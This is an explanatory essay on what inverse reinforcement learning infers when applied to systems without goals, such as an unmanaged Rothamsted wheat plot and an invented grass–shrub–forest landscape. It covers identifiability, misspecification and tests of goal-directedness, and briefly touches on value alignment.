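# Inferring objectives from observing systems that have no objectives

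## What does it mean to infer an objective, and when does a system have none?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates the objective behind a record of behaviour. An objective, or goal, is a state or outcome that a system selects its behaviour to bring about. Researchers built these methods mainly to learn from people, but the same calculations will run on almost any record of things changing over time, even if the system that produced it has no objective, as is probably true of a forest.

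In 1882 the staff of Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Harpenden, England, left about 0.2 hectares of wheat unharvested at one end of a field called Broadbalk and stopped cultivating the ground. According to Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk and Geescroft Wildernesses* (2018), the wheat competed badly with the weeds, and after four years the few self-sown plants were stunted and barely recognisable as wheat. Nobody has touched one half of the plot since, and ash, sycamore and hawthorn now dominate it, with ivy on the ground where the shade is densest. In about 1900 the staff began cutting all woody plants out of the other half every year. The part they still clear has coarse grasses, hogweed, nettles and knapweed.

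Suppose someone puts this history in a table with one row per year, gives it to a learning program, and asks what objective the untouched half has. The rows show wheat, then weeds, then trees in every later year. The plot has no objective, but someone could easily mistake this sequence for an attempt to become a wood.

### States, actions and rewards

The cleared half is easier to begin with because somebody there makes decisions. Researchers usually model a decision-maker with a Markov decision process, whose parts *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out in a form common to economics and machine learning. A state describes how things stand at one moment, such as whether the plot is under grass, scrub or trees. Forest modellers already use such states; *Transition and Gap Models of Forest Dynamics* (Acevedo, Urban and Ablan, 1995), for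 instance, assigns a small plot to a state by its dominant type of cover. An action is something the decision-maker can do in a state, such as cutting the woody plants or leaving them alone. The transition probability, written p(s′|s,a), is the chance that the next state will be s′ when the present state is s and the action is a. For example, grass that nobody clears has some chance each year of turning into scrub.

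A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Cutting every year is a policy, and so is tossing a coin each year to decide whether to cut. A reward function, r(s,a), assigns a number to each action in each state. For a manager who likes open ground and dislikes labour, a year of grass might add 3 and a year's cutting might subtract 1. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count now. At β = 0.9, a reward ten years away counts for about 35% of the same reward today. The decision-maker in the model follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

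Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a programmer can set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An observer who sees Rothamsted's staff cutting woody plants year after year can infer that they consider open ground worth the labour. The inference is right here, because the staff cut the plants so that open-ground vegetation can develop.

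### From behaviour to reward

To make that inference a program needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how preferences turn into actions. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best available action. People do not, so most methods allow for mistakes. The commonest way to do so is the softmax rule, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. It uses the value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s,a), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow:

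Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. The rule then gives the probability of each action as

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

where the sum runs over every action b open to the agent, and σ sets the amount of noise. Actions of higher value are exponentially more likely. If cutting has a value of 3 and leaving the plot alone has a value of 1, then at σ = 1 the manager cuts with probability 0.88. At σ = 0.5 the figure is 0.98, and at σ = 2 it is 0.73. As σ shrinks towards zero the manager always takes the better action, and as σ grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

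Inference uses the rule in reverse, working from actions to rewards. The program takes a candidate reward function, computes Q, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be for an agent with that reward. It repeats this for other candidates and favours the ones that make the record most probable. Bayesian versions keep a probability distribution over reward functions, partly because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes one such version as its starting point.

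Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust call dynamic discrete choice, each person always makes the best choice but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. Much of the IRL literature instead gives the agent a direct preference for randomising, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify in economic terms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defends one model of this second type on the grounds that an agent with limited reasoning may avoid strategies that a small mistake would ruin. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that all these models essentially assume that the agent behaves optimally by its own preferences, apart from some noise, and this shared assumption matters more here than the disagreement.

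With people, this assumption is crude but useful. It is much easier to show someone cleaning a table or scrambling an egg than to write down a reward function for the task. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues for inferring the reward rather than only copying the behaviour, because a machine that has learned the reward can outperform the people it learned from and do the task in new surroundings. Rawat and Rust describe a large commercial example, in which researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

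Another motive for inferring objectives is safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the premise that a robot should help people get what they value without initially knowing what that is. It changes the classical set-up, in which the person acts optimally and alone, into a game in which the person can teach the robot. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses IRL among the indirect routes to giving machines human values.

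From the start, Ng and Russell also intended IRL for "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system". A foraging animal might fit that description, but the untouched half of Broadbalk fits it less well. An ecologist can estimate the transition probabilities between the plot's states, but the record contains no actions, because there is no list of things the plot could have done instead. An analyst who wants to apply IRL has to supply that list, for example by counting each change of cover as a choice the plot made. Predicting next year's vegetation requires only the transition probabilities, which involve no judgment of better or worse.

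### Four systems that look alike in data

Four quite different systems can produce a record like Broadbalk's, in which things change for a while and then settle. An observer might predict what any of them will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

The cleared half, if the staff count as part of it, is a system pursuing a goal. The staff notice saplings, compare the plot with the open ground they want, and cut. They can also change their methods, as they did in 1986, when nettles appeared on a section that sheep had been grazing and they turned to occasional herbicide. In an influential 1943 analysis of such behaviour, Norbert Wiener and colleagues held that purpose in animals and machines amounts to control by negative feedback, in which a departure from the target triggers a correction (*Teleological Notions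 in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996). Warm-blooded animals hold their temperature in this way.

A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed. The bottom is an equilibrium, a state in which a system stays or to which it returns after a small disturbance. Gravity pulls the marble down the slope and friction brings it to rest, and it would rest just as well in a dent halfway up the side. Describing the marble as minimising its potential energy gives correct calculations but only restates the mechanics. Nothing selects among possible behaviours for the sake of the result, although the marble's return looks a little like feedback and would count as feedback under a loose enough definition. The old belief in a balance of nature drew on a similar picture of forests and fisheries.

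Natural selection produces things that look designed for a purpose, though nobody intended one. On one leading account, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts that did so helped their owners survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. Selection depends on which traits helped organisms survive and reproduce in the past, so a species it has shaped need not be pursuing a goal. The effects observed today may also differ from those that selection first favoured. Feathers, for example, may have spread as mating displays, then kept animals warm, and only later served for flight. Selection can also produce organisms that do pursue goals, such as caterpillars that search for leaves.

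The remaining possibility is a system whose parts pursue goals while the whole pursues none. *Stand Dynamics in Connecticut Hardwood Forests* (Ward, Anagnostakis and Ferrandino, 1999) covers 43,357 stems recorded on 10.5 acres of unmanaged woodland from 1927 to 1997. Between 1927 and 1967 the number of stems fell from 1,439 to 530 per acre, as growing trees took more light, moisture and nutrients and the weaker ones died. Over the full seventy years, birch, maple and beech rose from 37% of stems to 75%, and oak fell from 22% to 8%. Much of that shift followed the 1960s, when gypsy moth and canker worm caterpillars repeatedly stripped the trees during a long drought and many oaks and hickories died.

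The caterpillars were feeding, and the young trees were growing into the gaps. This explanation doesn't require the forest to have preferred birch. The thinning of the stand is a by-product, meaning that the parts of the forest regularly cause it but no mechanism in the forest exists to produce it.

Ecosystems usually go in this last class, for two reasons. A forest does not reproduce as a unit, with offspring that inherit its composition, so selection acts mainly on the organisms inside it. It also has no known part that compares its present composition with a desired one and corrects the difference.

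Some philosophers resist parts of this argument. In his account of selection, Frédéric Bouchard replaces the standard requirement of differential reproduction with differential persistence, and his 2013 chapter on functions argues from the evolution of ecosystems. If lasting longer can substitute for leaving more offspring, a forest might be a product of selection after all. Others define a part's function as what it contributes to maintaining an organised system, whatever the part's history. On that definition, it is at least an open question whether some ecosystems qualify. Daniel McShea and colleagues go further and locate goal-directedness in the larger "fields" that surround a system and direct its parts. Their critics reply that this counts too many systems as goal-directed.

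Bouchard's position would at most put ecosystems in the same category as hearts and feathers, as things shaped by selection. An ecosystem could fit that description without selecting its own behaviour to reach any state. McShea's position is the more direct challenge, because it would count a system as goal-directed even if the system doesn't select its behaviour this way. But it uses "goal" in a wider sense than the one that makes IRL informative about people.

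### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem with inferring what should happen from what happens. A section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739; Standard Ebooks edition) argues that reason alone does not discover vice and virtue. In one example, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overtops and destroys its parent. Hume argues that the relations are the same as in parricide, yet nobody finds the sapling guilty. He closes the section by complaining that writers on morality move from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining how the second follow from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes a long dispute over what he meant. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, which is the one that bears on learning methods, purely factual premises never entail an evaluative conclusion.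 On a narrower reading, people need some help from feeling to discover vice and virtue in the first place.

IRL starts from data that describe what happened and ends with a reward function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. The ranking enters through the behavioural model's assumption that behaviour reveals preference. IRL crosses Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" at this assumption, because an outcome's frequency is not evidence that the outcome is worth having without it.

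For people, the step from a fact about preferences to a claim about what ought to be has some support, but it needs a further premise. "The staff prefer open ground" is a statement of fact. It yields a normative target, a state that somebody treats as the one the system ought to be in, only when someone adds that the staff's preferences ought to count. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers a blanket version of that premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values they observe in people, and rejects it because people regularly behave badly.

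Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to an earlier step. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the machine, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. He adds that assuming people have a utility function, a single numerical scale for everything they value, only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. That seems too strong for estimation alone, because an economist can fit a utility function to car buyers without endorsing anything they want. The criticism is fair when a machine's builders intend it to act on the estimate.

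As far as anyone knows, the untouched half of Broadbalk has no preferences, so an estimate of them can't be right or wrong, and a machine designed to respect them would have nothing to respect. A program might still rank woodland above grass, and a manager might conclude that the plot ought to be woodland. But the ranking would come from the analyst's decision to count changes of cover as choices. The result would be a spurious target, one that comes from the observer's assumptions and not from the system observed.

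## What does a reward-learning method return when the system has no goals?

If unmanaged land could have developed in only one way, inverse reinforcement learning does not change the analyst's beliefs about the reward function. But if the analyst invents alternatives, the method returns a reward function, and what it rewards depends heavily on the assumptions that come with them.

An invented landscape, simpler than Broadbalk, makes it possible to check both claims by hand. It has a great many patches, each under grass, shrub or forest, and nobody manages it. Every year each patch changes its cover, or keeps it, with these probabilities:

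| Cover this year | Grass next year | Shrub next year | Forest next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Shrub | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Forest | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

A grass patch has a 35% chance of turning to shrub within the year, and a forest patch has a 10% chance of losing its trees, perhaps to fire or wind. Whatever its starting mix, the landscape settles near 6% grass, 17% shrub and 77% forest. About 18% of the patches still change cover each year after that, but each type gains as many patches as it loses. Suppose the analyst has watched long enough to know all nine probabilities exactly, so there is no sampling error.

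### A system with nothing to choose

Bayesian IRL begins with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before the analyst sees any data. It then applies Bayes' rule, which Mandyam and colleagues use in the form

p(R | data) = p(R) × p(data | R) / p(data)

where R is a reward function. The left-hand side, the posterior, is the probability of R after the analyst has seen the data. Everything the analyst learns comes through p(data | R), the likelihood. For each year of the record, the likelihood contains the chance that the agent takes the recorded action and the chance that the world then moves to the recorded state. Only the chance of the action depends on the reward.

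Now suppose that a patch has a single "action", which is to carry on. The sum in the softmax rule then has only one term, which is the same as the term above it:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = 1

The patch carries on with probability 1 whatever the reward, so the likelihood is the same number for every R. That number cancels from the top and bottom of Bayes' rule, leaving the posterior equal to the prior. An analyst who starts out 80% sure of "forest is good" over "grass is good" is still 80% sure after a thousand years of records, and that figure comes entirely from the analyst's prior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes in passing that watching an agent gives no information about its reward when the decision problem has only one action.

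Methods that return one best reward have the same problem. The test in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* accepts a reward if, in every state, the recorded action does at least as well as each alternative. When there are no alternatives, every reward passes. Ng and Russell break ties by favouring rewards under which the recorded action beats the alternatives by a wide margin, but this also requires alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it is always a possible solution. Zero is arguably the right answer for a forest, but fitting the data gives no reason to choose it over any other reward.

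The argument requires the program to compute the probability of each action given the state. The earliest Bayesian formula, as Mandyam and colleagues quote it, instead gives a joint probability of state and action, with p(s,a|R) proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where α plays the role of 1/σ. If a program scaled this to sum to 1 over all states as well as all actions, a record full of forest would favour rewards that make forest valuable, even with only one action available, because the program would treat the state a patch was in as something the patch had chosen.

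### Treating the next state as a choice

A softmax method yields a target only if the analyst counts next year's cover, or something like it, as an action. A grass patch can then "choose" grass, shrub or forest, and whatever it chooses happens for certain. Under this coding, the nine numbers in the table that described how patches change, P(s′|s), become the patches' policy. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) mentions this approach, in which transition probabilities become "a stochastic policy over deterministic actions", as one of two ways to read a model from this field.

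It remains to find a reward that would lead a softmax agent to follow this policy. With the noise σ set at 1, the agent's values satisfy two equations:

Q(s,s′) = r(s,s′) + β V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,s′))

where the sum runs over the three possible next states. Choose any three numbers at all for V(grass), V(shrub) and V(forest), and define the reward as

r(s,s′) = ln P(s′|s) + V(s) − β V(s′)

Substituting this reward into the first equation cancels the two βV(s′) terms and leaves Q(s,s′) = ln P(s′|s) + V(s). Taking exponentials gives exp(Q(s,s′)) = P(s′|s) × exp(V(s)). The probabilities out of any state sum to 1, so these exponentials sum to exp(V(s)), whose logarithm is V(s), as the second equation requires. The softmax rule then divides P(s′|s) × exp(V(s)) by exp(V(s)), so the imaginary chooser moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′|s), exactly the same as in the landscape.

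Cao and colleagues prove the general version, which also covers actions with uncertain outcomes. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, then for each choice of V, exactly one reward function produces that policy. The landscape has nine unknown rewards, but the record supplies only six independent numbers because each row of probabilities must sum to 1. This leaves the analyst free to choose the three values of V.

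The simplest setting is V = 0 for every state. The reward is then r(s,s′) = ln P(s′|s), the logarithm of how often each change happens:

| Cover this year | Reward for grass next year | Reward for shrub next year | Reward for forest next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | −0.51 | −1.05 | −3.00 |
| Shrub | −3.00 | −0.69 | −0.80 |
| Forest | −3.91 | −2.53 | −0.11 |

Common transitions get higher rewards than rare ones. The highest reward goes to forest that stays forest. The lowest goes to forest that turns to grass, which happens to a given forest patch about once in fifty years, even though an ecologist might regard an occasional fire as a normal part of the ecosystem.

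Rawat and Rust call log π(a|s) the "trivial estimator" because an analyst can always compute it and it always fits perfectly. For an agent that plans ahead, it generally differs from the true reward. Setting V to zero is optional, but some popular methods come close to doing so. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, assumes that a history becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. Cao and colleagues show that this is like assuming a constant value function, and therefore a short-sighted agent. A constant V would only add the same amount to every entry in the table above.

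### What an optimiser does with the inferred reward

A softmax agent with these rewards behaves just as the landscape does. But engineers often infer a reward to give to another program, which looks for the best policy and leaves out the noise. At β = 0.9, a reward repeated every year forever adds up to ten times its yearly amount, so keeping a forest patch as forest is worth −1.05 in total. A shrub patch is worth −0.80 + 0.9 × (−1.05) = −1.75 if it turns to forest at once, and −6.93 if it stays shrub forever. A grass patch is worth −1.05 + 0.9 × (−1.75) = −2.62 if it turns to shrub and then to forest, −3.94 if it turns straight to forest, and −5.11 if it stays grass.

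The optimiser therefore moves every grass patch to shrub and every shrub patch to forest, and lets no forest patch change again. Within two years the landscape is 100% forest, and fires and windthrow have stopped. Without the optimiser, a tenth of those forest patches would lose their trees within a year. The result follows from the softmax rule, which treats everything short of the best option as noise, including the fires that grass and shrub depend on, even though it looks like the undisturbed climax forest of early ecological theory.

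Even this target depends on the discount factor, β, which can't be inferred from the record. When V is zero, β drops out of the reward formula, so the same table of rewards fits the landscape at every discount factor, but the optimiser's plan still changes with β. Below about 0.15, the best plan keeps every patch as it is, because the most common event in each row is no change. Between about 0.15 and 0.72, it turns shrub into forest but keeps grass as grass. Above about 0.72, it turns everything into forest. A person might have a discount factor that an experimenter could estimate, but it is hard to see what would count as measuring one for a hillside.

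### Equally good rewards that lead to opposite plans

Other choices of V fit just as well, and some of them give very different rewards. With β again at 0.9, V(grass) at 20 and the other two values at zero, staying grass earns 1.49 a year, the only positive reward for staying put. Leaving grass earns a one-time reward of 19 for shrub or 17 for forest, and turning into grass earns a reward of −21 from shrub or −22 from forest. A reader would probably conclude from these rewards that the landscape values grassland.

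An optimiser with β = 0.9 still plans for 100% forest, as before. Along any path, the amount added on leaving a state cancels the discounted amount subtracted on entering it. Only the starting state's term remains, and it is the same for every plan. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes this kind of change, called potential shaping, which adds βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the landscape, Φ is −V.

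The cancellation works only if the discount factor is the one the analyst assumed when inferring the reward. A planner that uses a discount factor of 0.95 still chooses 100% forest with the log-frequency rewards, but with the other table it clears the whole landscape. Under that table, keeping a grass patch as grass is worth 1.49 × 20 = 29.8, and no plan that begins by leaving grass is worth more than 25.9. Turning a forest patch into grass is worth −21.9 + 0.95 × 29.8 = 6.4, compared with −2.1 for leaving it as forest forever. Both tables fit the record perfectly, so further observation would not have shown which to use. Rawat and Rust warn of the same danger when the transition probabilities change, because rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in new surroundings.

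### Rewards for states alone

Most people who ask what a landscape is "trying" to do have a state in mind, rather than a set of rewards for particular changes. If the analyst therefore allows only a reward r(s) for being under each type of cover, the value of choosing s′ from s becomes Q(s,s′) = r(s) + βV(s′). Because r(s) is the same for all three options, it cancels in the softmax rule, and the chance of each option is proportional to exp(βV(s′)), which does not depend on the patch's present cover. The model must therefore give grass patches and forest patches the same chance of being forest next year, when the true figures are 5% and 90%.

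Cao and colleagues express the general condition for a reward of this kind to fit as a system of equations. The system has one unknown for each state but one equation for each combination of state and action, so most observed policies don't satisfy it. When next states are coded as actions, a policy satisfies it only if all the rows of the transition table are identical.

If the analyst fits the model anyway to a long record from the settled landscape, the best available fit gives every patch a 6% chance of being grass the next year, a 17% chance of being shrub and a 77% chance of being forest, whatever its current cover. These probabilities match the long-run shares, so an analyst who checked only the shares would call the fit perfect. But nearly everything else is wrong. Cover no longer persists from year to year, shrub is no longer a stage between grass and forest, and 77% of grass patches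 become forest within a year. The fitted rewards place forest 2.9 above grass and 1.7 above shrub, so the model still implies a strong preference for forest.

### How assumed passive dynamics set the target

A state reward can fit the landscape exactly if the analyst also specifies how the patches would change with nothing steering them, which control theorists call the passive dynamics. In the linearly solvable Markov decision process, introduced by Emanuel Todorov, the agent directly picks the probabilities of its next state. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without a penalty on this choice, the agent would jump to the state with the highest reward. The model therefore penalizes the agent for departing from the passive dynamics. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is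 zero when they are the same.

Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, who applied the model to guppies, give the solution. If p₀(s′|s) is the passive probability and v(s) is the discounted total cost the agent expects from state s onwards, the best probability of moving to s′ is

p(s′|s) = p₀(s′|s) exp(−βv(s′)) / Σ p₀(k|s) exp(−βv(k))

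where k runs over the possible next states. The agent shifts probability towards states with low future costs, and the observer infers those costs from the size of the shift. Working back from v, the cost of being in state s is v(s) + ln Σ p₀(k|s) exp(−βv(k)). Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, stress that the policy determines the cost and value functions uniquely here, unlike in most IRL. That sounds like an escape from all the arbitrary choices of V, but the answer is unique only once the analyst has settled on p₀.

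If nothing is steering the landscape, the analyst can reasonably assume that the passive dynamics are the observed ones. Then p(s′|s) equals p₀(s′|s), and the formula holds only if exp(−βv(s′)) is the same for every next state. So v is constant, the state cost is (1 − β)v everywhere, and the method returns no preference.

An analyst who instead assumes that each type of cover is equally likely next year gets the state-only model again, which fits poorly and infers a preference for forest. Maximum-entropy IRL makes the same assumption, since it is, as Schafer and colleagues note, the special case of the linearly solvable model with uniform passive dynamics.

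A different starting belief about how the landscape behaves on its own reverses the inferred preference. Suppose an ecologist thinks grazing deer are holding the trees back and counts the grazing as steering. To model the landscape without steering, she halves each observed probability of grass and rescales each row to sum to 1. A grass patch left to itself would then stay grass 43% of the time instead of 60%. The other rows change little. A forest patch, for example, would turn to grass 1% of the time instead of 2%. Her model fits the record exactly and gives grass the highest reward, although the landscape is 77% forest. The deer were only feeding, but the model represents the effect as the landscape's preference for grass.

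| Assumed passive dynamics | Grass | Shrub | Forest | Fit to the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The observed transitions | 0 | 0 | 0 | Exact |
| Every cover equally likely | 0 | 1.1 | 2.9 | Poor |
| Observed transitions with grass at half weight | 0 | −0.44 | −0.42 | Exact |

The table gives the inferred state rewards at β = 0.9, with grass set to zero because only differences matter. An analyst could produce almost any other row by choosing different passive probabilities. For any set of future costs v, passive probabilities proportional to P(s′|s) exp(βv(s′)) make the observed landscape optimal.

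For machines, there is often an independent way to find the passive dynamics. *Hierarchy through Composition* describes a pole balanced on a cart, whose passive dynamics are the physics of the cart and pole without control input. An engineer can observe these by turning off the motor. The paper also mentions a random walk as the passive dynamics for moving around a grid, though this is more of a modelling convention. A forest has no known motor to turn off. If the analyst therefore assumes that the forest's observed dynamics are its passive dynamics, the method correctly returns no preference, but only because that assumption already implies the result.

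### What the general theorems prove

The landscape is a special case of problems that theorists have studied for ordinary agents. Ng and Russell characterised all the state-only rewards that make an observed policy optimal, including every constant reward. Cao and colleagues did the same for softmax policies and rewards that depend on the state and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state. With these rewards, an analyst can also raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing behaviour, provided the average reward for the action stays the same.

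For an actual agent, much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, or this shuffling between outcomes. An analyst with the right softmax model can therefore learn the agent's complete ranking of policies in that environment, even though many reward functions produce that ranking.

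Cao and colleagues also show how to reduce the ambiguity. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward is consistent with both. An ecologist could not meet the condition on transition probabilities by watching the landscape in wet and dry decades. When next states count as actions, the outcome of every action is certain in any weather, so a drought changes the patches' "policy" but not their "environment". The analyst would only get a second table of log frequencies, as if the patches' reward had changed.

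The other difficulty is misspecification, meaning that the assumed behavioural model is not the one that produced the data. Skalse and Abate study which mistakes still leave the analyst with a usable reward. No mistake does if the model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. With the softmax model, a wrong value of σ does not affect the inferred ranking of policies, and the analyst can still identify the best policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But none of the standard models guarantees that the analyst will identify the best policies if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong.

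Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that a reward inferred with a slightly wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed to be even roughly right. In 2022 they had supposed that it would be. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. The switch from forest to grass between β = 0.9 and β = 0.95 arises in the same way.

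The paper proves a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. Under any behavioural model in which policies vary smoothly with rewards, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that are nearly the maximum distance apart. For example, an agent that barely prefers forest to grass and one that barely prefers grass to forest both act almost at random.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show that IRL usually fails with people. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of them might not hold if the analyst could rule out most reward functions in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* also reports experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors but better models reduced them. But Freedman and colleagues (2020), whose work both papers mention, found that a wrong list of the agent's options can be catastrophic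 in some cases, and with a forest the analyst has invented the entire list. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility results show that learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't solve the problem.

All these theorems also assume that a true reward exists, and define error as the distance from it. A better behavioural model of a commuter can reduce that distance, but the landscape has no true reward, so there is no distance to reduce.

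A good fit also doesn't show the analyst that the system has no goals. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax of some set of Q values, and that every set of Q values comes from some reward. So once the analyst treats next year's cover as a choice, the softmax model will fit the landscape perfectly, whatever nonzero values the nine probabilities take.

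## Can any test tell a system that pursues a goal from one that does not?

Every possible behaviour fits some goal, so researchers have designed tests that require more than a good fit. One such test is whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a plain description does. The tests give mostly sensible results for simulated mice and robots. For a marble or a forest, the result changes with the options the analyst supplies, and an experiment on the system usually reveals more than a score computed from a record of its behaviour.

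### A goal for every behaviour

In his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can define a utility function over complete histories that assigns 1 to any history in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function. The same construction works for a marble or a wood.

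Shah was answering the argument that a capable AI must act as if it had a goal, because an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. He replied that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function over whole histories, so consistency doesn't imply a goal in the ordinary sense. Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), agreed that consistency doesn't require goals but argued that it still exerts some pressure towards them. An agent that cares a little about outcomes, and keeps losing what it cares about through inconsistent choices, has a reason to become more consistent. This pressure requires some existing concern for outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a hillside that changes from grass to birch and back again.

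McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result. They treat a system as a box that receives a sensor value and produces an action at each step. They assume the observer knows how the box would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is far more than a record could show. The observer invents a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor values. This world also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system can't see. It represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it supposedly wants, which is for success to happen at least once. Attributing these beliefs and this goal to the system is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of success in the imaginary world, however little that world resembles the real one.

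Every system has a permissible reading. For example, in a world where success is impossible, every behaviour has zero chance of success, so every behaviour is optimal. A stricter kind of reading requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one. All deterministic systems, and no others, have a reading of this kind. A system is deterministic if it always responds to the same history with the same action.

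The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats random and deterministic systems separately. If a system sometimes acts at random, its behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them does as well as the average, so the random behaviour can't be the only best one. For a deterministic system, the proof constructs a world where each step has a three-in-four chance of success as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour, and where success becomes impossible after a single departure. The system's own behaviour is then certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour might depart before its first success.

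A marble in a bowl is close to deterministic, so we can imagine a world in which its rolling is the uniquely best plan. There is no such world for a forest where wind blows trees down at random. A person who sometimes tosses a coin is in the same category as the forest, so this difference doesn't suggest that the marble has goals and the forest lacks them. Tossing a coin can even be the best plan for a forgetful agent. Suppose a driver must take the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed one. Her best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability one half.

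Requiring a reading to stay consistent over time doesn't remove the trivial ones. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a reading fits an agent with no limits on its memory, a version updated by a modified Bayes' rule will fit it at the next step. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a stricter kind of consistency. Each internal state of a machine stands for a belief, the beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires, and the outputs must be optimal given those beliefs. But they point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a hidden world, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

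McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. They don't recommend attributing goals to everything. They suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail is rarely if ever useful.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right reading

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that preferring simple explanations does not rule out far-fetched readings of what people want. The paper divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores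 the reward and produces that policy.

Suppose a woman eats chocolate every evening. At least three pairs of a planner and a reward predict her behaviour perfectly. In the first, the planner always produces this behaviour and the reward is zero, so she wants nothing. In the second, which is much like Shah's construction, the planner takes the best immediate action and the reward is 1 only for what she actually does. In the third, the planner takes the worst action and the reward is −1 only for what she actually does, so she always does what she least wants.

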